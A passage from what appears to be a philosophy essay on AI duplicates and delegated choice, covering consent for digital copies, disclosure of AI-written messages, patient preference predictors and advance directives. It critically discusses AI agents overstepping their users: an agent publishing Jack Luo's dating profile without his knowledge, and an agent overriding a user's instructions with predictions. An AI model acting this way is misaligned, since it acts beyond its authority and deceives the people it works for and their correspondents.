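
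The first condition is informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continuing use. The person must know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the duplicate before others meet it. They can withdraw at any time, and a new use needs new consent. Luo's profile fails this condition because he found out about it after it was public. Showing him a draft first would have been enough. A defender of the agent could object that asking again for every new use would produce endless prompts that people stop reading, but people rarely join dating sites. Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the harder problem of how close a resemblance must be before anyone needs permission. After the actress Scarlett Johansson refused OpenAI's request to use her voice, a ChatGPT voice appeared that many people thought sounded like hers.

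Consent also matters for people who never used the software. AFP found that one of MoltMatch's most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She told AFP she felt "very vulnerable". Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her photos, which would make this human fraud rather than an agent exceeding its instructions.

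The second condition, some minimal positive value, is easy to meet. Luo wanted to find love, and the profile might have helped. Danaher and Nyholm mean to exclude only pointless or harmful uses, and they don't count a fraudster's profit as value. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this bar may be too low, given the environmental costs of AI and the working conditions of the people who prepare its data. One dating profile contributes very little to either problem, so the objection applies more to the industry than to Luo's agent.

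Third, people must know that they are dealing with a duplicate. MoltMatch largely meets this condition because its premise is that agents do the flirting. But a visitor who knows that an agent wrote Luo's profile will still assume that he wanted one. Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition addresses this problem for Luo, but the visitor cannot check whether he consented.

The fourth condition is appropriate mitigation of risks, which Danaher and Nyholm consider the hardest to satisfy because digital copies are easy to share and hard to destroy. By default, they put the burden on whoever has the most control. MoltMatch could have required users to confirm a profile themselves before it appeared. That would have caught Luo's profile, but it would not have helped Chong if the person confirming was the one who had taken her photos. Nectar AI, the company behind this version of the site, did not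 respond to AFP's request for comment. What counts as "appropriate" has to vary with the stakes, though a critic could say this makes the condition too vague to rule anything out. For a profile that its subject can delete, a confirmation step and a working delete button may be enough.

Finally, the duplicate must stay out of situations that call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening who sends a duplicate instead, even though it matters to the spouse who is listening. Kozlovski and Makhortykh mention an advertisement from the 2024 Olympics in which a father asks Google's Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to a hurdler. Google withdrew the advertisement after complaints that such a letter should be personal. A dating profile seems to require less personal involvement, since matchmakers have long introduced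 people by description. The conversation after a match is different, because the two people are trying to find out whether they like each other.

Expectations like these can change. In some cultures, people pay professional mourners to show respect at a funeral, though elsewhere this would look cold. If everyone on a dating site knows that agents handle the first hundred messages, using an agent insults nobody. But this defence depends on both sides knowing the custom, and Luo didn't know he was taking part in it.

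Danaher is more cautious about duplicates than the principle might suggest. In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he writes that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate. He also declined to have himself duplicated when he appeared on the Pondering AI podcast episode *Technical Morality with John Danaher*. His caution is consistent with the principle, because an act can be permissible and still unwise. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* accepts the five conditions but argues that enforceable legal rights must back them. Chong's case supports this argument, since the ethical verdict on her photographs is obvious and she still wanted someone to take them down.

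### A ghostwriter, a labelled assistant and an imitation

Even if Luo had consented to the profile, that would not have settled what he owed its readers. They had an interest in not being misled about anything likely to affect their decisions, such as whether to reply and how much to reveal about themselves.

A human ghostwriter often misleads nobody. Audiences know that politicians use speechwriters, and the politician reads the speech and stands behind it. But a ghostwritten love letter can mislead its reader. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian lets the more eloquent Cyrano write to Roxane for him, then discovers that Cyrano has been sending far more letters than he knew about. Roxane has fallen in love with the man in the letters. Unlike a politician's audience, she has no convention that would lead her to expect a ghostwriter, and the voice is exactly what she cares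 about.

An assistant that identifies itself avoids that mistake. If a message begins "This is Hanna's AI assistant", Tom can discount any charm in it and ask to talk to Hanna herself. But the assistant can still make false claims about her. For example, it would be false to write "Hanna was so touched by your invitation" if she was asleep on a flight and hadn't seen it.

When an agent imitates its user without disclosure, the recipient has no label or convention to signal that the user may not have written the messages. If the user reads and approves each one, the practice comes close to ghostwriting, which is acceptable in most everyday correspondence. If nobody reviews them, the recipient responds to attention that no person is giving. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes an extreme case that came to light in October 2026, when Anthropic was reported to have uncovered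 a studio in China running more than 20 dating app variants for American users. The apps advertised themselves as fully human, but three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. Unlike the users courting those AI profiles, a match of Luo's would have had a real man to meet, though his profile did not describe him quite accurately.

One reason to disclose is that a sender can do it in one line, whereas a recipient can't detect a good imitation even by trying. Secret imitation also harms people who never use it, because once it is common, a sincere letter becomes harder to believe. Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that real products should generally disclose AI involvement and keep secret imitation for a narrow range of low-stakes uses. Their paper nevertheless opens with an imagined virtual chief of staff that answers your email as you would, "with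 recipients none the wiser".

There are also good reasons not to label routine messages. If Hanna has told her assistant that she is free at three, the dentist's receptionist who reads "Three o'clock works" has been told the truth and doesn't need to know more. If every such message had a label, people would soon ignore the labels, as they do permission prompts. Labels could also embarrass people who use AI because they are dyslexic or writing in a second language, and who have read every word before sending it.

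That argument covers messages that only convey information, provided the information is true and the user has authorised the assistant to give it. It does not cover the reply to Tom's dinner invitation, because he would take "Lovely, count me in" as a sign that Hanna was pleased to hear from him. For regular correspondents, a single notice that an assistant handles the diary could replace a label on each email. The user needs to have at least read any message that expresses affection, confesses something or apologises, and a label is a poor substitute for that.

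If Luo's profile had found him a match, the other person could have arrived expecting the man in the profile, with his midnight ride. That person might also have left the early flirting to an agent. Luo had not set out to deceive anyone, but once he knew about the profile, staying silent would have made him responsible for the deception. He would have had to explain how the profile came about before asking whether they still wanted to meet.

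## The unconscious patient and the software that predicts a choice

Jack Luo's agent could have shown him a draft of his dating profile, but doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, and waiting is itself a decision not to treat her for now. Doctors often face this situation. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units result from decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of patients can make those decisions themselves.

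Doctors in many Western countries work through three standards in order. They first look for an *advance directive*, or living will, in which the patient recorded what treatment she wanted. If she left none, or it doesn't cover her condition, they turn to *substituted judgment*, in which a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, tries to make the decision she would have made. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the doctors decide by her *best interests*. German doctors also act on best interests when they can't establish a patient's presumed wishes in an acute emergency, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025).

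Some countries give the patient's wishes less legal force. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) explains that doctors in Singapore, when deciding whether to resuscitate a patient, need not follow her care plan or even the decision of a proxy she legally appointed. The law asks them to consider her best interests.

An advance directive is consent given before the act. Substituted judgment depends on hypothetical consent, and the best-interests standard does not depend on consent.

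### Quinlan and Saikewicz

Two American rulings helped to establish substituted judgment. In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for two periods of about fifteen minutes and never regained consciousness. Her father asked the courts for the power to have her ventilator removed. Friends recalled her saying that she would not want machines to keep her alive, but the New Jersey Supreme Court found these remarks too remote and impersonal to carry much weight. It still ruled in 1976 that she had a right to refuse the treatment. Since she could not use that right herself, her guardian and family could judge whether she would have used it. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable prospect of recovering consciousness. Quinlan was able to breathe without the ventilator and lived until 1985.

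Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with leukaemia, had a mental age of under three and had spent most of his life in state institutions. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 50% chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months. Most patients who can choose accept the treatment. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts explained why it had allowed doctors to withhold it. The court asked what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent but had to take into account his actual present and future incompetence. He would have felt the side effects without understanding the reason for them.

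The court's question makes sense for Quinlan, who had lived long enough to have views about how she wanted to live. Saikewicz had never been competent, so the judges had to invent his choice. They had good reasons for sparing him the drugs, but those reasons concerned his welfare, and calling the result his own judgment added nothing to them. Substituted judgment applies only to someone who once had relevant preferences or values, even if nobody recorded them well.

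### How often relatives guess right

The best-known estimate of surrogates' accuracy comes from a 2006 review of 16 studies. As Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), researchers asked patients who could still make their own decisions whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in imagined situations. In one scenario, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke, with little hope of waking, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped. The patients' surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

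Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' preferences no more accurately than the next of kin whom state law would appoint, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* reports a similar result from later research, in which people's own planning for future care did not predict how accurately they reported their partners' preferences. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives accuracy figures from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with better predictions.

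The studies used imagined situations because nobody can check a surrogate's answer against what an unconscious patient wants now. People may feel differently when they are actually ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Some of the surrogates' errors may therefore reflect patients who would have answered differently a month later.

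The 68% also measures what surrogates can predict, which may differ from what they decide. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. A daughter may know that her mother would refuse another operation and still ask for it.

A high accuracy rate can also hide very poor prediction. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of patients correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

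Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the agreement they observed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement they would expect by chance, given how often each group says yes, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the stroke drug, observed agreement was 96.0% and chance agreement was about 95.1%, so kappa was (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or roughly 0.18. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18 and was just below zero in one scenario.

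The 68% figure alone doesn't establish the claim, which advocates of predictive software often make, that surrogates do little better than chance. It would be a modest success if half of the patients had wanted each treatment, and a failure if 80% had.

### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict a patient's choice as well as a relative could. They based the rule on opinion surveys, including one in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would refuse it otherwise.

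On the scenarios with suitable data, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of them described the patient's prospects only in words, so the researchers had to decide whether phrases such as "unlikely" to wake counted as good or bad news. Even so, relatives who had known the patient for years were not measurably more accurate than a rule based only on her condition.

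In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more detailed version, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how they would build it. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient could no longer decide, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate how likely the patient was to want a treatment.

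Shalowitz and colleagues had already imagined this working for a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 said they would refuse antibiotics in that condition, they wrote, this would be strong evidence that he would refuse them too. The 90% is invented, and real data would rarely be so one-sided. They saw three ways to use such a prediction: relatives could consult it, it could replace the relatives' decision, or people could choose between a relative and the software in their advance directives.

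### Predicting from the patient's own words

Group data can't identify the one woman in ten who disagrees with everyone like her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a predictor that learns from the individual. They illustrate the need for it with S, a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to go on feeding her through a tube. The predictor would work as follows:

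1. S would ideally have agreed in advance to its use and chosen which of her data it could draw on. If she had not, her surrogate could give permission.
2. Its developers would gather text by or about her, such as emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires about treatment. They could add what her relatives know.
3. They would *fine-tune* a language model on this text, which means training a general model further so that its answers reflect her. To give medical evidence more weight, they could run the model through her questionnaire answers more times than through her shopping history.
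4. Her doctors or family would ask it about the feeding tube. It would predict what she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision and how sure she would be.
5. They would weigh that prediction with everything else they knew about her.

A model that sounded like S might still mispredict her choices, as with Maya's twin. When Earp and colleagues made the proposal, they could cite models that imitated a philosopher's writing or predicted film ratings and survey answers. Apart from some informal experiments of their own, they knew of no work that had used language models to infer an individual's treatment preferences. They acknowledged that going from film ratings to life-or-death decisions was "no small leap". Two years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had still not completed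 and formally tested a detailed prototype.

### What the tests have shown

The first predictor built with machine learning appeared in September 2025. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a test on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used the kind of information a hospital record might hold, and the most personal one added information on the person's preferences. The researchers divided the data into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model was tested on people it had learned from. All three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

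Sim and colleagues tested a system closer to a personal agent. They recruited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, most of whom had personal or family experience of serious illness. In each round, participants entered their preferences into the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then used it to consider whether they would want CPR. The five situations ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with the family in disagreement.

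Two other studies tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on simulated patients whose choices researchers had generated from real patients' data. The patients in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* chose between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. Those in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* chose between donor kidneys that would last different lengths of time.

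| Test | People | What the software learned from | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | 1,811 real | Survey data about them | Up to 70.6% |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 real | Preferences they had just entered | 86.7% (agreement) |
| *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* | 50 simulated | Their earlier choices | About 70% |
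| *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* | 605 simulated | One earlier choice, or three | 75.5%, or 78.2% |

The Swiss result is the most informative because it involved many real people and a comparison with their partners. But it covers only one decision, and whether 70.6% accuracy is good depends on how many participants wanted CPR. If 65% did, always predicting "yes" would come within six points of the best model. The software also didn't read anyone's emails, so the study didn't test the system Earp and colleagues had described.

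The Singapore figure of 86.7% is higher, but it comes from only 15 people and at most 75 decisions. Participants had told the system what they cared about minutes earlier, so their agreement shows that it could apply stated preferences to a new case, which is easier than reconstructing the wishes of someone who left only old messages. Sim and colleagues built it mainly to learn what role people would give such an agent. Some participants wanted a tool to help them think, and others wanted a proxy whose decisions a human would approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them, and for people like them the alternative may be a doctor who knows nothing about them. The same figure appears on NUS Medicine's page about a related Singapore project, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, but it seems to refer to this result.

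The simulated patients are even weaker evidence. A statistical model produced their choices, so those choices are probably more regular than those of real people, who get tired, misread questions and sometimes contradict themselves.

No hospital appears to use this software routinely. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that clinics had not adopted a predictor 18 years after researchers first suggested one.

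### Predicting people outside medicine

In 2024 researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people. According to Earp and colleagues, an AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours about their childhood, career and political opinions, and a language model then used the interview to answer survey questions as that person would. The simulations matched people's original answers about 85% as well as the people's own answers did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

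Earp and colleagues write that if medical predictions could reach about 85% accuracy, they would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later, while the surrogates' 68% is the share of answers they predict correctly. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation that scored 85% would predict 68% of them correctly, the same as the surrogates. The comparison also puts the simulations at a disadvantage, because many survey questions offer more than two answers and are harder to guess than a choice between treatment and no treatment. A fair comparison would test both on the same medical questions.

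Results from ethical choices are less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined choices between two patients for a donated kidney. When researchers showed language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions, the models became little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained separately for each person on the same 20 examples predicted correctly about 82% of the time, so the examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. Hanna's assistant may likewise be poor at predicting her next reply to an invitation, even if it has read all her earlier ones.

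### What a correct prediction leaves out

Even if the software predicted S's choices correctly nearly every time, critics would still object that predicting her choice is different from letting her choose. People form many preferences by weighing one wish against another and deciding which matters more. When software predicts the result, S has not done this weighing, which would have made the choice her own.

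Earp and colleagues answer that S can't go through that process now, whoever decides for her, and that substituted judgment aims only to respect the autonomy she once had. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts relatives' guesses but rejects software's, but it doesn't turn the guess into a decision by S. Two groups of commentators have suggested that the software draft a person's advance directive while she can still decide, so that she can correct and approve it. Its predictions would then become her instructions, provided that she considered them properly and didn't just click through the screens.

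Critics also argue that respecting a patient means deciding on grounds he would recognise. The Native American man with pneumonia might refuse antibiotics because of his faith or because he watched his brother die slowly, but the group predictor would rely on his education and ancestry. The personalised version partly answers this objection because it relies on what he wrote. Its defenders add that relatives often know what someone wants without knowing why, and that nobody thinks less of a son who honours his father's refusal without understanding it.

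Language models can also produce reasons for their predictions. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, the software predicts that a patient called John would not want to live without being able to communicate, and cites an email he wrote saying so in 1990, after a friend's father had a stroke. A relative could find that email, check it and ask whether John still thought so decades later. But the explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its prediction, because the model may have selected the email afterwards. The email would be just as useful to the relative if a search engine had found it.

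*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for personalised predictors, which John's case illustrates. If he wrote clearly about his wishes, his family mainly needs to find what he wrote. If he wrote only about football and his garden, a model trained on those messages may have little to work with. The dilemma is less convincing for people between these extremes, whose scattered remarks might together show something about their wishes that no single remark does. The Singapore and Swiss tests don't establish whether this happens.

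Even a sound prediction may have too much influence when presented as a number. Some critics worry that exhausted relatives will find it hard to disagree with software that reports an 87% chance that their mother would refuse treatment. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use it, and that a disagreement might lead a relative to notice that his own fears or money worries were affecting his judgment. That could happen, but a grieving son would have to defend his knowledge of his mother against a percentage.

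### People who do not want software to predict them

A patient may care who or what predicts her choice, and what information the prediction is based on. She may be happy for her sister to guess but hate the idea of a hospital computer reading her emails, even if the computer would be right more often. Earp and colleagues accept this and say the system should be voluntary and people should be free to exclude particular sources. Her objection is easy to respect if she states it in advance.

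The difficulty is that many people will never have heard of such a system. In 2024 Earp and colleagues listed four options for these patients without choosing one: ask a surrogate for permission, use only public information, go ahead without permission, or don't use the predictor at all. They also hope the software could predict how a patient would want others to make the decision. This is circular for someone who would object to the method itself, because the hospital would have to read her emails to learn that she did not want anyone reading them.

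It is better to ask her surrogate first, because a sister can often answer that question without opening the inbox. As with the archive behind the imitation game, even if she would not have minded having her messages read, that isn't consent from the people who wrote to her.

Patients do seem to care about accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Surrogates are more protective of their role. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a main theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided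 by the patient's best interests, which a predictor of the patient's wishes could not have helped them judge.

### Whose wishes the errors override

Two predictors can be equally accurate but cause very different harm. If 800 of 1,000 patients want CPR and 200 do not, a program that always predicts consent is right 80% of the time but wrong about every patient who would refuse. Another program could also be right 80% of the time but wrongly predict refusal for 100 patients who want CPR and consent for 100 who don't. If doctors followed the second program, some patients who wanted CPR would die without receiving it.

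Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that developers should penalise a wrongly predicted refusal more heavily during training than a wrongly predicted acceptance, because doctors and relatives can still review a decision to treat. That is reasonable, but unwanted resuscitation can break a patient's ribs and leave them for weeks on machines they dreaded, so the penalty should not be so large that the program never predicts refusal.

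The errors may also be concentrated in particular groups. Ahmad points out that Black patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural values and partly because of a history that gave them reason to distrust hospitals. A model trained on these records might treat being Black as a predictor of wanting CPR, and so be wrong about a Black patient who does not want it. Forcing the model to recommend CPR equally often for both groups could be worse, because that would override real differences in what people want. Surrogates in the interview study also feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care.

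Ahmad expects models based on the individual patient's data to do much better. They would avoid some stereotypes, but would probably work best for people who write a great deal in a language the model handles well, and worst for people who rarely email anyone. Relatives, too, may predict some patients' choices less accurately than others'. In one study of African-American dialysis patients, patients and surrogates agreed on end-of-life goals only 35% of the time. If software did worse than relatives for one group and better for another, its average accuracy across both would be a poor guide to whether anyone should use it.

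### "She would have said yes"

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two claims that substituted judgment combines. The factual claim is that the patient would have made a certain choice, and the moral claim is that her surrogate should therefore make it for her. Better software could help only with the factual claim.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a well-known reason to doubt that hypothetical consent can morally justify an act. Writing in 1973 about imaginary agreements in political philosophy, he argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have sold it on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to take it for $100 on Wednesday. By the same reasoning, an unconscious patient who would have agreed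 to an operation has not agreed to it. If surgeons may operate, it must be for another reason, such as that the operation will save her life.

Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent when sovereignty is at stake. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), he argues that it can still matter to autonomy in the other sense, because it can show whether an act would alienate a person from her deep commitments. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness has lost a great deal of blood. She carries no card refusing transfusion, but her family and her whole adult life make it clear that she would refuse. She has made no decision about this transfusion, so her sovereignty does not settle the matter, but giving her the blood would conflict with the faith around which she built her life. If she would merely have preferred the drip in her left arm, using the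 right arm would not alienate her from any deep commitment.

A follower of Dworkin could reply that her faith is an actual fact about her, and that this fact justifies withholding the blood. What she would have said is then only evidence of her faith. I think this reply is largely right, but anyone who makes it concedes most of what Enoch needs. Her commitments aren't specific to this hospital or this injury, so her family works out what they require here by asking what she would say. The reply also explains why the painting is different. The owner was willing to accept $100 because he didn't know what the painting was worth, so his willingness isn't evidence of what he holds dear.

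These two ideas of autonomy can require opposite predictions. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient who would have refused an intravenous drug only because he was terrified of needles. Replying to another critic, they say the predictor should recommend the drug if it fits his deeper values, even though he would have said no. In Enoch's terms, they put non-alienation above sovereignty. That is defensible while he is unconscious and cannot feel afraid, but it lets the software's designers decide which of his refusals count. A surgeon could use the same reasoning to dismiss the Witness's refusal as fear.

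That choice also creates a problem for the accuracy figures, because the tests compare predictions with the answers people give. If a man answers no because he is terrified of needles, a predictor must reproduce his phobia to be scored correct, and one that did what Earp and colleagues want would be marked wrong.

Hypothetical consent is a stronger reason to act when the person cannot decide in time and someone else has to choose for them, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Witness's doctors are in that position, but Hanna's assistant could have left the answer to her. Even if it predicted her replies correctly 95% of the time, that accuracy would be a reason to draft the reply but not to send it. Similarly, a surgeon repairing a hernia may be just as sure that his patient would like him to remove a harmless mole while she is under anaesthetic, but he can ask her when she wakes up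 that afternoon.

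## Instructions that outlast the person's mind, wishes or life

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik regularly visited a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She told him she was reading mystery novels, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She painted much the same picture in every art class. Firlik wrote in a medical journal in 1991 that she was one of the happiest people he had known.

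Ronald Dworkin, who had denied that a hypothetical contract binds anyone, made Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, famous in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asks readers to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed the disease, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her earlier wishes are on record, so nobody has to guess them. But Margo is awake, enjoys her days and has forgotten the document.

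Dworkin thinks that respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive she signed. He distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are in things people do because they enjoy them, such as playing softball or eating well. *Critical interests* are in what a person believes makes her life good as a whole, such as raising her children well or keeping her independence. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her critical interests are the ones she had when she signed. She may have thought then that a long decline in other people's care would spoil the life she had made.

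Dworkin also thinks we should respect people's choices because choosing lets them shape their lives by their own character and convictions. If the reason were instead that people usually know what is good for them, Margo's old document would count for little, since she wrote it without knowing how contented she would be. Margo has lost the ability to shape her life in this way, so on his view her present wishes don't count against the document as a newer decision would. He concedes that doctors might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but says that treating her would violate her autonomy.

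### The case for the present Margo

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin's theory would make bad policy. Many people take life one day at a time rather than planning it as a single story with a fitting end. People who sign such documents may know little about dementia beyond what frightens them. A competent patient can change her mind when she learns that an illness is more bearable than she expected, but Margo can't revise her document to reflect what her life is like now.

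Dresser also draws on the idea that personal identity over time depends on memory and character. If dementia destroys enough of both, the woman who signed may have no more authority over the woman who now has dementia than over a stranger. This argument goes too far, because it would also undermine Margo's claim to her own pension. Dresser doesn't need it, because even if the two women are the same person, doctors would be withholding a simple treatment from someone who is enjoying herself, for the sake of a concern she no longer has.

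The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's claim that people with dementia have lost the ability that makes choices worth respecting. In a 1999 article, she distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. Someone who values a thing thinks she could be mistaken about its worth, and would consider it a loss to stop caring about it. A man with Alzheimer's may want a biscuit and forget it a minute later, but he may also take pride in helping with a psychologist's research and think bingo is a waste of his time. He doesn't need to remember his whole life to have such values, and other people can do the planning he can no longer do. Jaworska concludes that a patient who can still value things should still have a say, even if her values now differ from those she recorded.

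Whether Margo still has a say depends on facts the story leaves out. If she merely enjoys her sandwiches, Jaworska's argument doesn't help her, though Dresser's does. Dworkin's conclusion is easiest to accept if Margo had foreseen the case and written, for example, that she wanted no antibiotics even if she seemed perfectly happy. If she wrote a general refusal out of fear of misery, she may not have meant it to apply to a contented life, and when the cure is easy, that doubt is a good reason to treat her.

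Dutch courts have ruled on a harsher version of this dispute. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked in writing for euthanasia but no longer spoke about it consistently. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she stirred during the injection. Prosecutors charged the doctor, a court acquitted her, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a written request. Dutch law also requires unbearable suffering, so Margo would not have qualified.

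### Tied to the mast

A *Ulysses contract* is an instruction in which a person asks others in advance to overrule her later. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go.

The best-known use of self-binding directives is in bipolar disorder. Someone who has repeatedly spent her savings and lost a job during manic episodes may, while she is well, ask her doctors to admit her to hospital at the first signs of the next episode, even if she refuses at the time. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021, 82% of 565 people with the disorder endorsed the idea, most of them because their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

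Such a contract is defensible when its author has experienced the state she is guarding against and will recover to judge what others did. The contract should name the signs that trigger it, and someone with nothing to gain should confirm them. It should authorise no more than the danger requires, and she must be able to cancel it while she is well. Margo's document meets these conditions poorly, because she had never had dementia before and will not recover to judge what the doctors did.

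Dworkin himself limits these contracts. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later pleads for one. Dworkin says doctors should treat the man if he is competent when he pleads, because his plea is a new decision. If he is temporarily deranged and would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered, they should follow the document. The right response therefore depends on his condition when he pleads, which his earlier signature can't establish.

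Suppose that Hanna often emails her former husband late at night and regrets it in the morning. She tells her assistant to block anything she sends him after eleven, however much she insists. At half past twelve she insists on sending an email. She may be tired or have had some wine, but she is competent, so under Dworkin's test her new instruction takes precedence. The assistant also can't distinguish an email she will regret from news that their daughter is in hospital. It could reasonably hold the message until morning if Hanna had chosen that delay and could still override it for something urgent. If she had instead told it to send her acceptance of a job abroad even if she got cold feet, the assistant should not send it once she objects, because her doubts may be sound and she could not withdraw the acceptance afterwards.

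### A shopping list from twenty years ago

Most of what an assistant stores about a person is less dramatic than a refusal of treatment. Suppose Hanna has been a vegetarian since she was nineteen because she thinks killing animals is wrong. In 2026 she tells a shopping agent never to buy meat, and in 2046 the agent is still following that rule.

If a competent person asks for ham, the agent should buy it, even if she once told it not to. It might check that she meant it, but her old instruction has no authority over her new one. Even without a new instruction, the old one becomes weaker evidence of what she wants as the years pass. For example, she may have told the agent to keep Sunday evenings free because her daughter had swimming lessons, and the agent may still be declining Sunday dinners when the daughter is in her thirties. If the agent had stored the reason along with the rule, it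 could have noticed that the reason no longer applied.

The debate about Margo applies only if Hanna has lost the capacity to decide. Suppose that she has dementia and asks for ham because she has tried some and liked it. Dworkin would count her conviction about animals as a critical interest and her taste for ham as an experiential one, so his argument supports the old rule. Dresser would ask how the rule benefits a woman who no longer remembers why she made it. Jaworska would ask whether Hanna merely likes ham or now believes, for example, that people should eat what a host has cooked. The agent may not need to choose between these views, because it can look for something else that Hanna would enjoy as much, which would respect her conviction with almost no loss of enjoyment. Neither the Sunday rule nor a preference for aisle seats expresses a conviction, so Dworkin's argument gives them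 no special weight after she loses capacity.

One could also build an agent that changes as it predicts Hanna would. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that the most faithful copy of a person over a long period is one that changes as she would have changed. A copy of Hanna that stayed as she was in 2026 would resemble her less every year. This is a sensible standard for imitation but a dangerous basis for acting in her name. An agent might predict that Hanna would have given up vegetarianism by now, because many people do, and replace her actual instruction with that prediction.

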